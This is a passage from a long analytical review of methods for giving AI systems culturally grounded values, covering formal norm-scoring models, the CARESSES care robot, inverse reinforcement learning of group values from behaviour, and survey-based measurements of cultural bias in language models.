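Measuring only the final state can miss the difference between the two rules in the hospital example. If the son hears on Monday and his mother on Tuesday, then by Wednesday both know, as they would if she had heard first. Unless the description of the final state records who heard first, the two rules get the same score, even though the families are arguing about the order. Montes and Sierra mention that one could score every state along the way instead. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, do something close to this by averaging the change in preference at each step. In their example of a self-driving car, a rule of always driving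 slowly scores 0 on safety, and one of driving fast when it is safe scores about −0.22. But with an average, one disastrous step counts for less the more uneventful steps there are in the journey.

### Ranking values instead of weighing them

People often find it easier to rank values than to say how much more one matters than another. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020) therefore uses a ranking instead of numerical weights. A later paper from the same group, *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023), also starts from a ranking but converts it into numbers.

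They judge acts directly, regardless of consequences. For each value, two numbers from −1 to 1 represent how praiseworthy it is to perform the act (a) and to skip it (b). A rule that obliges people to perform the act promotes the value by (a − b)/2. A rule that forbids the act has the opposite effect. A permission counts as some fraction of an obligation, and the decision-maker has to choose that fraction. The program multiplies each promotion by the value's relevance and adds up the results. Among the sets of rules without contradictions or redundancies, it picks the one with the highest total.

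Serramia and colleagues use a running example about people who find rubbish in their way. A rule obliging them to clean it up promotes civility by 0.4 and harms timeliness by 0.5. Civility ranks above timeliness. To turn the ranking into numbers, the method gives the lowest value a relevance of 1 and each higher value a relevance equal to the sum of those below it plus 1. Civility therefore gets 2, and the rule scores 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.3. A rule obliging people to clean up all the rubbish they can see scores 0, and one permitting them to kick rubbish aside scores −1, so the method selects the first rule.

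They say that no conversion is universally right, and the example's result is quite sensitive to which one is used. If civility had a relevance of 1.2, it would still rank first, but every rule would score below zero, so the best choice would be to have no rule. At 6, the rule about cleaning up everything in sight would score highest, at 2.0 against 1.9. The same ranking can therefore lead to three different policies, and the choice between them depends mostly on the conversion.

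#### Three countries, two values

Serramia and colleagues also applied the method to real data from the 2017 European Values Study, which is related to the World Values Survey. They asked which rules on divorce and on adoption by same-sex couples would suit Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic, given two values, religion and permissiveness. The relevance of religion was the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives, and the relevance of permissiveness was the share who did not. They scored adoption on each value by how much the corresponding group agreed that same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples.

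| Country | Religion important | Adoption, scored by religious respondents | Adoption, scored by the others | Total for permitting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Albania | 72% | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.62 |
| Czech Republic | 22% | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The method recommends permitting both acts in Sweden and the Czech Republic and forbidding both in Albania. Swedes and Czechs rank the two values the same way, but religious Swedes favour adoption and religious Czechs lean slightly against it. Religious Swedes are also far more favourable to adoption than Albanians who don't consider religion important. Serramia and colleagues conclude that one needs to know how a society interprets its values as well as how it ranks them.

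The figures support this even more strongly than the paper points out. With Albania's weights, permitting adoption would still score 0.49 in Sweden, and with Sweden's weights it would still score −0.60 in Albania, so the priorities make no difference to the result for these two countries. Only the Czech total changes sign with Albania's weights, falling to −0.03.

However, the calculation probably doesn't use values at all. The scores appear to be the two groups' average answers, and the weights are the groups' shares of the population. Apart from missing answers, the weighted total is therefore just the country's average opinion on same-sex parents, which an official could have taken directly from the survey without mentioning religion or permissiveness. Real grounding would require an account of how adoption affects religion as a value, independently of whether religious people like it.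 Serramia and colleagues present the case as an illustration, and it's a useful one, but it doesn't show that a general survey can provide grounding.

### A care robot that starts with a guess

All these examples are simulations or calculations on paper. CARESSES, a project that the European Union and Japan funded from 2017 to 2020, put a written model of culture into a machine that people used. Its researchers programmed Pepper, a child-sized talking humanoid robot, to keep older people company in care homes, and specialists in transcultural nursing advised them on what information to give the robot.

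The robot's knowledge base has three layers. The first contains concepts and topics of conversation that could apply to anyone. The second records how likely each topic or habit is to matter to people from a given national group. The third stores what the robot has learned about the particular person. For example, the second layer may indicate that a Japanese resident probably looks forward to celebrating New Year with her family. The robot may bring up the subject, but if she says she can't stand New Year, it stores her answer and stops relying on the guess.

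This is a sensible use of a national average, because a wrong guess about holidays leads only to one awkward question. In the diagnosis case, the question itself can do harm. If the assistant asks a patient after her biopsy whether her son should hear bad news first, she learns that there is bad news, so the assistant would have to ask before the test.

Papadopoulos and colleagues reported the project's randomised trial in 2022. Residents of care homes in England and Japan received a robot with the full cultural system, a robot with a more limited version, or their usual care. Those with a robot had it for up to 18 hours over two weeks, and 33 people completed the trial. Emotional wellbeing improved significantly with the full system compared with usual care, but loneliness and physical health did not. The two robot groups combined also did better than usual care on emotional wellbeing, so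 the benefit may have come from having a robot to talk to. With about 11 people per group, the trial was unlikely to detect a modest effect of the cultural knowledge itself.

CARESSES comes closer to a complete method than the formal models do, since it has evidence, a way to correct it, and a test with the people concerned. This is partly because its problem is easier. Most of its knowledge is about habits and tastes, and a robot choosing a topic of conversation seldom has to sacrifice one value for another.

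### Who writes the 0.2?

In the worked example, the choice depended on whether telling the family scores 0.2 or 0.8 on privacy. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it flips when that score passes 0.5. Osman and d'Inverno expect the people concerned to agree on the abstract labels and engineers to write the properties underneath. Montes and Sierra give the designer "complete control" over what a value means. McKinlay and colleagues warn that when guidelines describe values vaguely, developers have to interpret them and may do so inconsistently across settings. A written grounding function doesn't remove that problem, but it shows where the interpretation took place.

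Even experts can make mistakes when they write a value as a formula. Osman and d'Inverno's formula for balanced give and take reverses the single mothers' rule. It counts the property as satisfied when a member's requests outnumber their offers, and the score rises with the ratio of requests to offers. If the largest possible ratio is 5, a member who has asked for help eight times and offered it twice scores 0.75, while one who has asked twice and offered eight times scores −0.75. Software that followed the printed formula would reward the people the single mothers wanted to discourage.

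### Values that people refuse to trade

In a weighted sum, enough of one value can make up for the loss of another. Many people don't think about their deepest commitments this way. A patient may feel that no amount of family harmony makes up for a doctor going behind her back, and a son may feel that nothing makes up for letting his mother face the news alone.

*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) describes two alternatives, a partial order and a threshold. A partial order ranks one option above another only where the comparison is clear. In the diagnosis case, telling the family is better for family duty and telling only the patient is better for privacy, so neither ranks above the other. This represents the conflict accurately, and it might be the right moment to call a nurse, but it leaves the machine without a decision rule. A threshold sets a minimum score. If no option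 may score below 0.5 on privacy, telling the family is ruled out at 0.2, whatever the weights, but allowed if privacy belongs to the household and the score is 0.8. Thresholds match the way people talk about things one simply doesn't do. They can also rule out acts that would do a great deal of good, and then someone has to judge whether the threshold is right.

### National scores as personal weights

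Weights are hard to get, but taking them from Hofstede's country scores or a country's average ratings on Schwartz's values can lead an assistant to act against many people's own values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's average weight for family duty is 0.6 and individual weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. An assistant that used the average would tell every patient's family. But about 34% of patients would have a weight below 0.54, the point at which the choice changes, and by their own values the assistant should have told only the patient.

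Schwartz's ratings at least come from individuals, so an assistant could use a patient's own answers. But if she rates one value 6 and another 3, that does not mean she would give up two units of the second for one of the first. Her ratings also do not show whether she wants the same balance when the subject is cancer.

### Upkeep, and the case for writing things down

Written values go out of date, and Barez and Torr admit that their method has no way to keep up with changing norms and has not been validated empirically. Osman and d'Inverno give a small example of the upkeep involved. Suppose the uHelp app first measures give and take by how often it has picked a member to help. Some members volunteer repeatedly but are never picked, so they can no longer ask for help. The designers then have to add a second measure that counts offers, which they can do in an afternoon, but only after someone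 has noticed the unfairness and complained.

Defenders of explicit values can reply that such a repair is possible because the values are written down. Montes and Sierra say that programs that reason with explicit values require someone to encode a lot of information, but are transparent and easy to explain. For example, one of their tools divides the credit for a result among the rules that produced it. For equality, it attributes 0.50 of the total gain of 0.61 to the tax rates and only 0.01 to the fine, so a legislator who cared only about equality could drop the fine and lose almost none of the gain.

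The best argument for writing values down formally seems to be that people can find and dispute the assumptions. Anyone who reads the uHelp formula can see that it is upside down and correct it by swapping two words. A patients' association could object to the 0.2 on the grounds that privacy in their community belongs to the household. If a language model tended to tell families first, the same association could complain about the behaviour but would struggle to find the assumption behind it.

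But the advantage shrinks as the model grows. Ten values and fifty kinds of act require 500 scores for each group. More are needed if the scores depend on the situation, and the Japanese physicians' answers about diagnosis and life support suggest they should. Few patients' associations would check all the scores, which is one reason researchers would like machines to learn the scores and weights from what people do.

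## Can a machine learn a group's values by watching how its members behave?

Children learn much of their culture by watching other people, and some researchers think a machine could learn values the same way. Their main technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and searches for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

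A widely used version has five steps:

1. An engineer describes the situations people can be in and the acts open to them, and counts how often people end up in each situation.
2. The program guesses a reward function.
3. It works out a policy that does well by that guess.
4. It calculates how often this policy would lead to each situation.
5. Where people turn up more often than the policy does, the program raises the reward, and where they turn up less often, it lowers it. It then goes back to step 3, until the two sets of counts are close.

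The program can learn from people who sometimes make mistakes, because it assumes only that they choose an act more often when it leads to more reward.

### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Suppose a program watches a doctor in Tokyo who has bad news for 20 patients and tells the son first every time. The doctor may value family duty, or he may want to avoid complaints from sons. Or he may want to pass on the news promptly, and the sons arrive at the hospital earlier. Each explanation gives a reward function that predicts exactly what he did, so the program couldn't tell which is correct even after another thousand identical cases.

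*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) traces the problem to three causes. First, a reward function that gives every situation the same reward makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever people do. Second, measuring rewards on a different scale doesn't change behaviour, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same acts as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Third, the observed behaviour may be too limited to distinguish two reward functions that differ in more than scale, as with the doctor.

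Only the problem of limited behaviour can be solved, by watching the same person in other circumstances, such as on days when the mother arrives before her son. Amin and Singh prove that a small number of such experiments is enough if the observer can rearrange the environment at will. But their proof assumes that the person always acts optimally and pursues the same rewards everywhere, and a hospital can't control which relative arrives first.

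More data of the same kind often doesn't help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well. They analyse this for programs that learn from demonstrations and for programs that learn from comparisons between courses of action.

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an engineer who only wants the best policy can use any reward function that has the same best policies as the true one. If the hospital assistant only met sons who arrived first, it would act the same way under all three explanations of the doctor's behavior. But the explanations lead to different acts in new cases, and handling new cases is the main reason to learn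 a reward function instead of copying what doctors do.

### Different goals or different conventions

People in two cultures can also behave differently even when they want the same things. Nouri, Georgila and Traum, in *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving. People in Japan drive on the left and Americans drive on the right, though both want to travel safely and efficiently.

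Nouri and colleagues used the Ultimatum Game to separate goals from conventions. In this game, one player proposes how to split $100 and the other accepts or refuses, but a refusal leaves both with nothing. Earlier experiments had recorded offers and refusals in the United States, Japan, Israel and Yugoslavia. Nouri and colleagues built simulated players that matched those records, then learned a reward function for each country and role from features such as the player's own gain and the other player's gain.

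They then trained a program to play in one country with a reward function learned from another. If the countries differed only in their conventions, a borrowed reward function should match human behaviour about as well as the country's own. They measured the mismatch with human behaviour on a scale where 0 means identical. For players making offers, the mismatch was between 1.27 and 2.84 with the country's own reward function and between 3.32 and 19.84 with a borrowed one, so players in different countries seem to have different goals.

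Nouri and colleagues conclude that cultures vary in their goals, but their results are less clear for the players who accept or refuse offers. The reward function learned from Israelis scored between 0.08 and 0.12 in all four countries, hardly worse than the 0.06 to 0.11 scored by the functions learned from each country's own players. One set of goals is therefore nearly enough to explain how people in all four countries responded to offers. The reward functions from the other three countries did badly when applied elsewhere, and the researchers suspect that some of the learning runs had not converged.

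### Sharing onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults living in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player ran a kitchen for 60 seconds, putting three onions in a pot for every soup and earning 10 points for every soup delivered. A chef in the neighbouring kitchen had to walk much further for onions and kept calling for help. The player could leave an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time away from her own soups. Players didn't know that the other chef was a computer program.

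The researchers expected Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had found Latinos in the United States to be more collectivist on average. In Round 1, the Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered and the White participants shared 0.14. In Round 2, everyone moved to the worse kitchen, and a randomly chosen half had a neighbour who gave them onions. Everyone returned to the better kitchen for Round 3. Those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as in Round 1, while the others' sharing hardly changed.

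The program learned only from the 2,958 recordings from Round 1. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when she put it in her pot or on the bridge. Eighteen numbers described each situation, including the player's position relative to the stove and whether the other chef was holding an onion. The program learned one reward function from each group. For comparison, it learned a third from only the recordings in which players shared the onion, and a fourth from only those in which they kept it.

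Both groups' reward functions put a high value on onions in the player's own pot. If that is worth 1, it was worth 0.27 in the Latino reward function for the other chef to have an onion, and 0.08 in the White one. To compare the reward functions as a whole, the researchers rescaled the rewards and calculated:

sharing ratio = average reward per step while sharing an onion / average reward per step while cooking with it

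The reward function learned from kept onions had the lowest ratio, followed by the White function, the Latino function and the function learned from shared onions. This is the order one would expect if the learning had worked.

Oliveira and colleagues then applied the two groups' reward functions to six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same in one. The sharing ratio was higher for the Latino group's reward function in all six. People had played only in the original kitchen, so the result shows that the difference between the two reward functions holds in new kitchens, but not that either one predicts what people would do there.

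### From onions to money

A more ambitious test used a problem about money instead of the kitchen. One agent starts with 5 units and a poorer one with 2, and at each of 100 steps both lose 1 or, less often, 2 units. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps the first agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one receives 2. At each step the first agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit. Its income averages 1.25 units per step and its expenses 1.2, so it can't afford to donate freely. The agent with the Latino reward function donated more often than the one with the White reward function. Both tended to donate more when they had plenty and the poorer agent had run out.

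But the researchers did the hardest step themselves when they decided that "other agent has onion" was a case of "other agent has the resource" and that "onions in pot" was a case of "I have the resource". They then carried the learned values over unchanged, so an agent that gains 0.27 whenever the other one has money was almost bound to donate more than an agent that gains 0.08. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they made this link by hand and that features chosen this way can introduce bias.

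No humans played the donation game, so nobody knows whether Latino and White participants would differ in it as the agents did. If they didn't, the researchers say, the AI would be culturally misaligned. They cite a study of Maasai men in Kenya as a reason to expect such a mismatch. In that study, *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (Cronk, 2007), one player could give money to another, the experimenter multiplied the gift, and the second player could return some of it. In half of the 50 games, the players heard the statement "This is an osotua game". *Osotua* is a Maasai word for gift-giving relationships based on obligation, need, respect and restraint. Both players gave less in those games than in the other half.

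The rules were the same in both versions, so a program trained on behavior from only one would learn a reward function that fails in the other. It would need information about what people think they are doing as well as what they can gain. Generalizing from onions to money is doubtful for a similar reason. Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) found that sharing among the Maasai depended on the kind of resource, how socially close the other person was, and the combination of the two.

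Oliveira and colleagues reply that their study is a proof of concept, and that a usable system would have to learn from many tasks and settings. That is fair, but their case for the method is still incomplete. They admit that a simpler program could copy each group's average behaviour in the kitchen just as well. Inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to be better because what it learns carries over to new situations, but they have not yet compared its behaviour in new situations with people's.

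### How much of the difference was cultural?

Even in the kitchen, the evidence for a cultural difference is modest. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports in a footnote that gender, age, race and political orientation together explain only 8% of the variance in sharing. The published test result implies that the Latino–White difference alone accounts for about 4%, which is similar to the 5 to 7% of variation in attitudes toward AI that lies between countries. A reward function for the average Latino participant would therefore describe many individuals badly.

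The difference was also statistically significant only in Round 1. One minute of help from a computer program roughly doubled people's sharing, while Latino participants had initially shared about 1.7 times as much as White participants. If a value is something lasting that guides choices, it is odd that a minute in the worse kitchen could change its apparent strength so much. Perhaps the players were learning what kind of game they were playing.

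Gender also complicates the comparison. The earlier version reports that men shared about 10% more than women, an effect twice the size of the difference between the cultural groups. Men made up 48% of the Latino group but only 22% of the White one. This imbalance could account for between a quarter and a half of the raw gap, depending on how one reads those figures. The group difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, but they trained the program on recordings sorted only by group, so the values of 0.27 and 0.08 partly reflect gender.

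The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Players shared the onion in 476 of the 2,958 recordings and put it in their own pot in the other 2,482. At three onions per soup, those 2,482 onions make at most 827 soups, so players shared at least 0.58 onions per soup, well above the group averages of 0.14 and 0.24. People who shared a lot and delivered no soup might explain part of the gap. The averages may instead be the fraction of onions that players gave away, since 476 out of 2,958 is 16%, but the Latino group shared more under either explanation.

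Players earned no money for soups, so they gave up only points by helping, and the researchers suspect this may have exaggerated the difference. Both groups lived in the United States, and "Latino" covered anyone with ancestors from Latin America. Comparing two groups in one country keeps laws and institutions roughly constant, but it doesn't show how well the method would work for families in Tokyo and Stanford.

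### Learning what a value means

The onion program learned what to reward without learning what altruism means, and the researchers supplied that word. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead start from a list of named values and learn what each value means separately from how important it is. In their "multi-objective formulation", every act in every situation gets one reward for each value, and an agent's overall reward is the weighted sum described in the previous section. Adding up a value's rewards over a course of action shows how well those actions serve that value.

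They don't learn the meanings from behaviour because choices can leave some comparisons unknown. Someone who always chooses option *a* over *b* and *c* hasn't shown whether *b* is better than *c*. People who know the field therefore compare two courses of action on one value at a time and say how much better one serves it. They answer with a number between 0 and 1, which should follow from the two actions' scores on that value by the same formula used for choice probabilities in the experiment with 829 users. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give 0.73.

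Few people could produce such numbers directly, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest having them rate each course of action on a simple scale and converting the ratings. A plain ranking would not be enough, because the program later has to weigh one value against another. They prove that under certain assumptions the program recovers the true scores for the courses of action it has seen, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices. Once the program has learned what each value means, it uses inverse reinforcement learning to find how much weight each agent gives each value.

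The researchers' first simulation puts a firefighter in a burning high-rise building, with 1,200 possible situations and seven possible actions, such as evacuating people or preparing equipment. The two values are professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. The program saw 10,000 comparisons for each value. Whatever weights the researchers then used to combine the values, the program ranked more than 98% of new pairs correctly using the meanings it had learned. The program also estimated the weights almost exactly, for example 0.401 and 0.601 when the true ones were 0.4 and 0.6.

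In the second simulation, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network, and the values are sustainability (low fuel consumption), comfort (slower roads) and efficiency (short travel time). The program learned what the values mean almost perfectly and chose the same routes as every simulated driver, apart from ties, but it got some of the weights badly wrong. The table shows three of the ten drivers, with the values in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

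| True weights | Learned weights | Average scores of the driver's routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | −6.80, −8.99, −4.82 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | −6.80, −8.99, −4.82 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | −6.77, −9.06, −4.81 |

The first driver doesn't care about sustainability and the third doesn't care about efficiency, but their routes score almost the same on all three values. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so watching the drivers can't show whether they care about speed or fuel. A machine that mistakes one for the other does no harm until fast roads stop saving fuel, for example because the drivers switch to electric cars. In a hospital, family duty and protection from distress might be just as hard to tell apart if relatives usually withhold news for both reasons.

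### Why simulated drivers leave the cultural question open

These simulations went well as a test of the mathematics, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built the agents to behave exactly as the method assumes. The agents all understand the values in the same way, combine them in a weighted sum and consider anything else only to break ties. The researchers also gave the program each agent's complete policy, whereas an observer of real drivers would see only some of their trips. They acknowledge that people in some societies, such as multicultural ones, don't all understand values in the same way, and say their main aim now is to find suitable real data.

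Two related studies from the same group go a little further. One of them, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), uses 3,492 choices that 388 people in Switzerland made between train routes. These were real people, but they only said which route they would prefer, and nobody observed them travelling. The researchers also defined the values themselves, using features such as time and cost, so the study can't show whether the participants understood those values differently.

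The other study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single average for a society with several clusters of people, each with its own weights and policy. The program forms the clusters from people's preferences, so it doesn't have to assume that ethnicity or nationality marks the right groups. That would have suited the onion data, where most of the variation was within the two groups. So far the researchers have tested this version only in artificial environments, and it still gives each value the same meaning for everyone.

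It does include a measure, coherence, that could show when this is a mistake. Coherence is the share of comparisons on which a value's common meaning agrees with a person's own, averaged over everyone. Suppose half of a town thinks that telling a son his mother's test result breaches her privacy more than telling nobody, and the other half sees no difference. No single meaning can agree with more than half of the town, so coherence on that comparison can't exceed 0.5. The study assumes near-consensus, which would put coherence close to 1. A researcher could instead measure coherence in a real population and treat a low figure as a sign that people differ over meaning as well as priorities.

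### The two studies against the yardstick

| Part of a working method | Oliveira and colleagues | Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of values | Rewards for features of a game | One reward function for each named value, plus weights |
| Evidence | About a minute of play from each of 300 people | Simulated agents |
| Grounding | A hand-made link from onions to other resources | Learned from comparisons, with one meaning for everyone |
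| Decision rule | Maximise the reward learned from the group's behaviour | Maximise one agent's weighted total |
| Test with the people concerned | None outside the original kitchen | None |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues supply more of the method, because they can learn grounding without relying on an engineer's guess. Their approach would still need a great many answers, since even the artificial firefighter took 10,000 comparisons for each of two values. The researchers list the limited time of human experts as a drawback. Neither decision rule covers what to do when people disagree. The onion program merges the group's members into one reward function, and the other method leaves each agent with its own weights.

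A proper test of the onion study would take comparatively few resources. The researchers could invite people from both groups to play the donation game and check whether each agent predicts its own group's donations better than the other agent does. They could also ask the players whether they would want a machine to give away their money based on such predictions.

### Watching people or asking them

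Behaviour has some advantages over stated judgments as evidence of a group's values. Observing it doesn't depend on translating a word like "privacy", and people who describe themselves as generous in a survey may not share when they have the chance. A program that keeps observing people could also detect changes in their practices that an older survey would miss.

But people often do things they don't value. A doctor may tell the family first because the hospital has always done so, or because he fears a lawsuit. A patient may let her son handle everything because she can't read the forms. Even free choices can differ from considered views. Moral Machine players favoured people of high status in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider. In a survey, people can object to what they and their neighbours do, but a program that only watches behaviour cannot record the objection.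 Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that such a program could pick up prejudice and discrimination where they are common. They suggest filters, though someone would have to decide what to filter out.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask people what the values mean and infer from their behaviour how much weight they give each one. This seems sensible, but the weights can still be wrong if the program lacks information about the pressures people face. Suppose women in some district hardly ever question a doctor because their husbands scold them afterwards if they do. The method allows an engineer to include such penalties in her description of the environment, and the program could then attribute the women's silence to the scolding. If she leaves the scolding out, the program will infer that the women value deference. Recordings of consultations are unlikely to reveal the scolding, so she would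 have to ask the women.

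## Which cultures' values do language models express, and can this be measured?

Because language models learn from human writing, they may favour the values of some cultures even before engineers try to give them particular values. Researchers usually test this by giving a model questions from a survey of human values and comparing its answers with people's. In most such tests since 2023, models have answered more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere. It is less clear how precise these measurements are, or whether they predict what a model will do when someone asks it for help.

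### How to compare a model with a country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and from Pew's international polls. They put them to a chat model from the AI company Anthropic, which they do not name, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then compared these probabilities, P, with the shares of people in a country who chose each option, Q. Their measure of similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. If M is the average of P and Q, then:

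distance = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

The distance is 0 if the two sets of answers are identical and 1 if they have no option in common.

One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. If we assume for simplicity that everybody else chose democracy, the average share for "a strong economy" is 21.3%, and the two sums are 0.267 and 0.145. The average of those sums is 0.206, so the distance is √0.206, or 0.45, and the similarity is 0.55. The same calculation produced the other rows of the table.

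| Compared | Share choosing a strong economy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Model and Americans | 1.35% and 41.2% | 0.55 |
| Model and Turks | 1.35% and 48.67% | 0.49 |
| Model and Russians | 1.35% and 83.08% | 0.22 |
| Americans and Russians | 41.2% and 83.08% | 0.63 |

The model is closest to the Americans, but on this question the Americans are closer to the Russians than to the model. A country can come first in a ranking by similarity even if the model doesn't resemble any of the countries very much.

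Other researchers place the model on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which has two axes, survival to self-expression and traditional to secular. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) take the model's answers to the ten survey questions behind the map, subtract the average human answer from each, and divide by how much human answers vary. They then use two sets of weights, computed from the human data, to convert the ten numbers into a position on the map. The cultural distance between a model and a country is the straight-line distance between their points.

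This measure is easier to picture than the other, but it loses more information. A model that always answers 5 would get the same position as a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 9.

### The first results

The Anthropic model's answers to the original questions were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from a particular country would respond did make them most similar to the answers of people there, but Durmus and colleagues found that some of the new answers were stereotypes. When asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. About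 31% of actual Russians called it unacceptable, and 42.1% called it acceptable.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, final version 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues used the map to compare five OpenAI models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o) with 107 countries and territories. For all but GPT-3, they averaged the answers over ten wordings of the prompt, such as "an average human being" and "a world citizen". All five models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland and furthest from Jordan.

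They then told each model to answer as a person born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the distance for 71% of countries. The table shows the average and some of the extremes.

| Country | GPT-4o's distance with no country named | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| All countries, average | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
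| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

Oddly, GPT-4o answered almost exactly like the average Finn until the prompt asked it to answer as one, and then its answers moved by at least 2.2 units. Naming a country seems to make the model answer from its representation of that country, which may bring its answers closer to the average Jordanian's but further from the average Finn's. The older models responded less to the instruction, and GPT-3's average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11.

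### Models tested in 2026

Newer models still tilt Western, though their positions vary a good deal. The investor Tunguz (2026) describes a test in which *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 models. Most fell in the self-expression half of the map. A model's company or country of origin was a poor predictor of its position. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 Flash were close together, while two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 and V4 Flash, were far apart.

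Eren and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS, all of which anyone can download. They told the models to answer as people in 234 occupations. The answers mostly stayed in the Western-leaning part of the map, but they were more secular when the models answered as accountants or cybersecurity workers, and more traditional when they answered as people in religious occupations.

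In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 World Values Survey questions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, choosing those on which countries disagree most, and repeated the test with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet answered 52 of the questions. Its answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and most weakly with those of Libya (0.28). They matched 13 other countries more closely than the United States (0.77).

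On most of the questions, Claude's answer also lay beyond the range of all 90 countries, and Pourdavood concludes that it takes positions no human population holds. If a country's position means its average answer, this is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose 60% of a country's people rate homosexuality as 10 on a scale of justifiability from 1 to 10, and the rest rate it 5. The average is 8, so a model that answers 10 is more extreme than the country's average but agrees with most of its people. Averages nearly always fall short of the ends of a scale, whereas Claude tended to repeat a single answer, giving the same one in all five runs for 40 of the 47 questions that he could check.

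### How one model brings countries closer together

Even a model with a Western tilt could preserve the differences between other countries. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026), from the IMT School in Lucca and the University of Florence, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini preserves them. The researchers asked the model how justifiable 13 acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), in the languages that each country had used for the same survey questions.

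The distance between two countries is the square root of the average squared difference between their answers to each question. In an invented example, people in two countries rate divorce at 8 and 4, and abortion at 7 and 3, so the distance is √((4² + 4²)/2) = 4. If the model's answers in the two countries' languages are 8 and 7 for divorce, and 7 and 6 for abortion, the distance is only 1.

The model brought many Western and non-Western countries closer together, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. This pattern depended heavily on the topic.

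| Topic | Acts | The model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking civic rules | Fare dodging, tax cheating, bribes, false benefit claims | Much harsher, with almost no variation between countries |
| Personal and bioethical questions | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to Western averages in all languages |
| Public order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside the West |
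| Political violence | One question | Generally more accepting, with more variation between countries |

Most of the compression comes from the second row. One passage in the paper describes the model as more restrictive than non-Western publics on these questions, but the paper's formula and discussion imply that the model is more permissive.

The method itself causes some of the compression. The questions didn't name a country, so the model gives almost the same answers for Spain and Bolivia, which both used Spanish, whatever their people think. Most Kenyan interviews took place in English, which moves Kenya toward Britain. Shared languages can't explain why the model moves countries like Jordan toward the West, since no Western country used Arabic. But they do mean the study partly measures how little a language reveals about where its speaker lives. The study also covers only one small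 model, so the pattern may differ in others.

### Right and wrong inside the model

In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2025) looked inside models for a cause of cultural mistakes. They studied Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama-3.1 (8 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion). They tested each size before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests and suit human preferences, for a total of 12 models.

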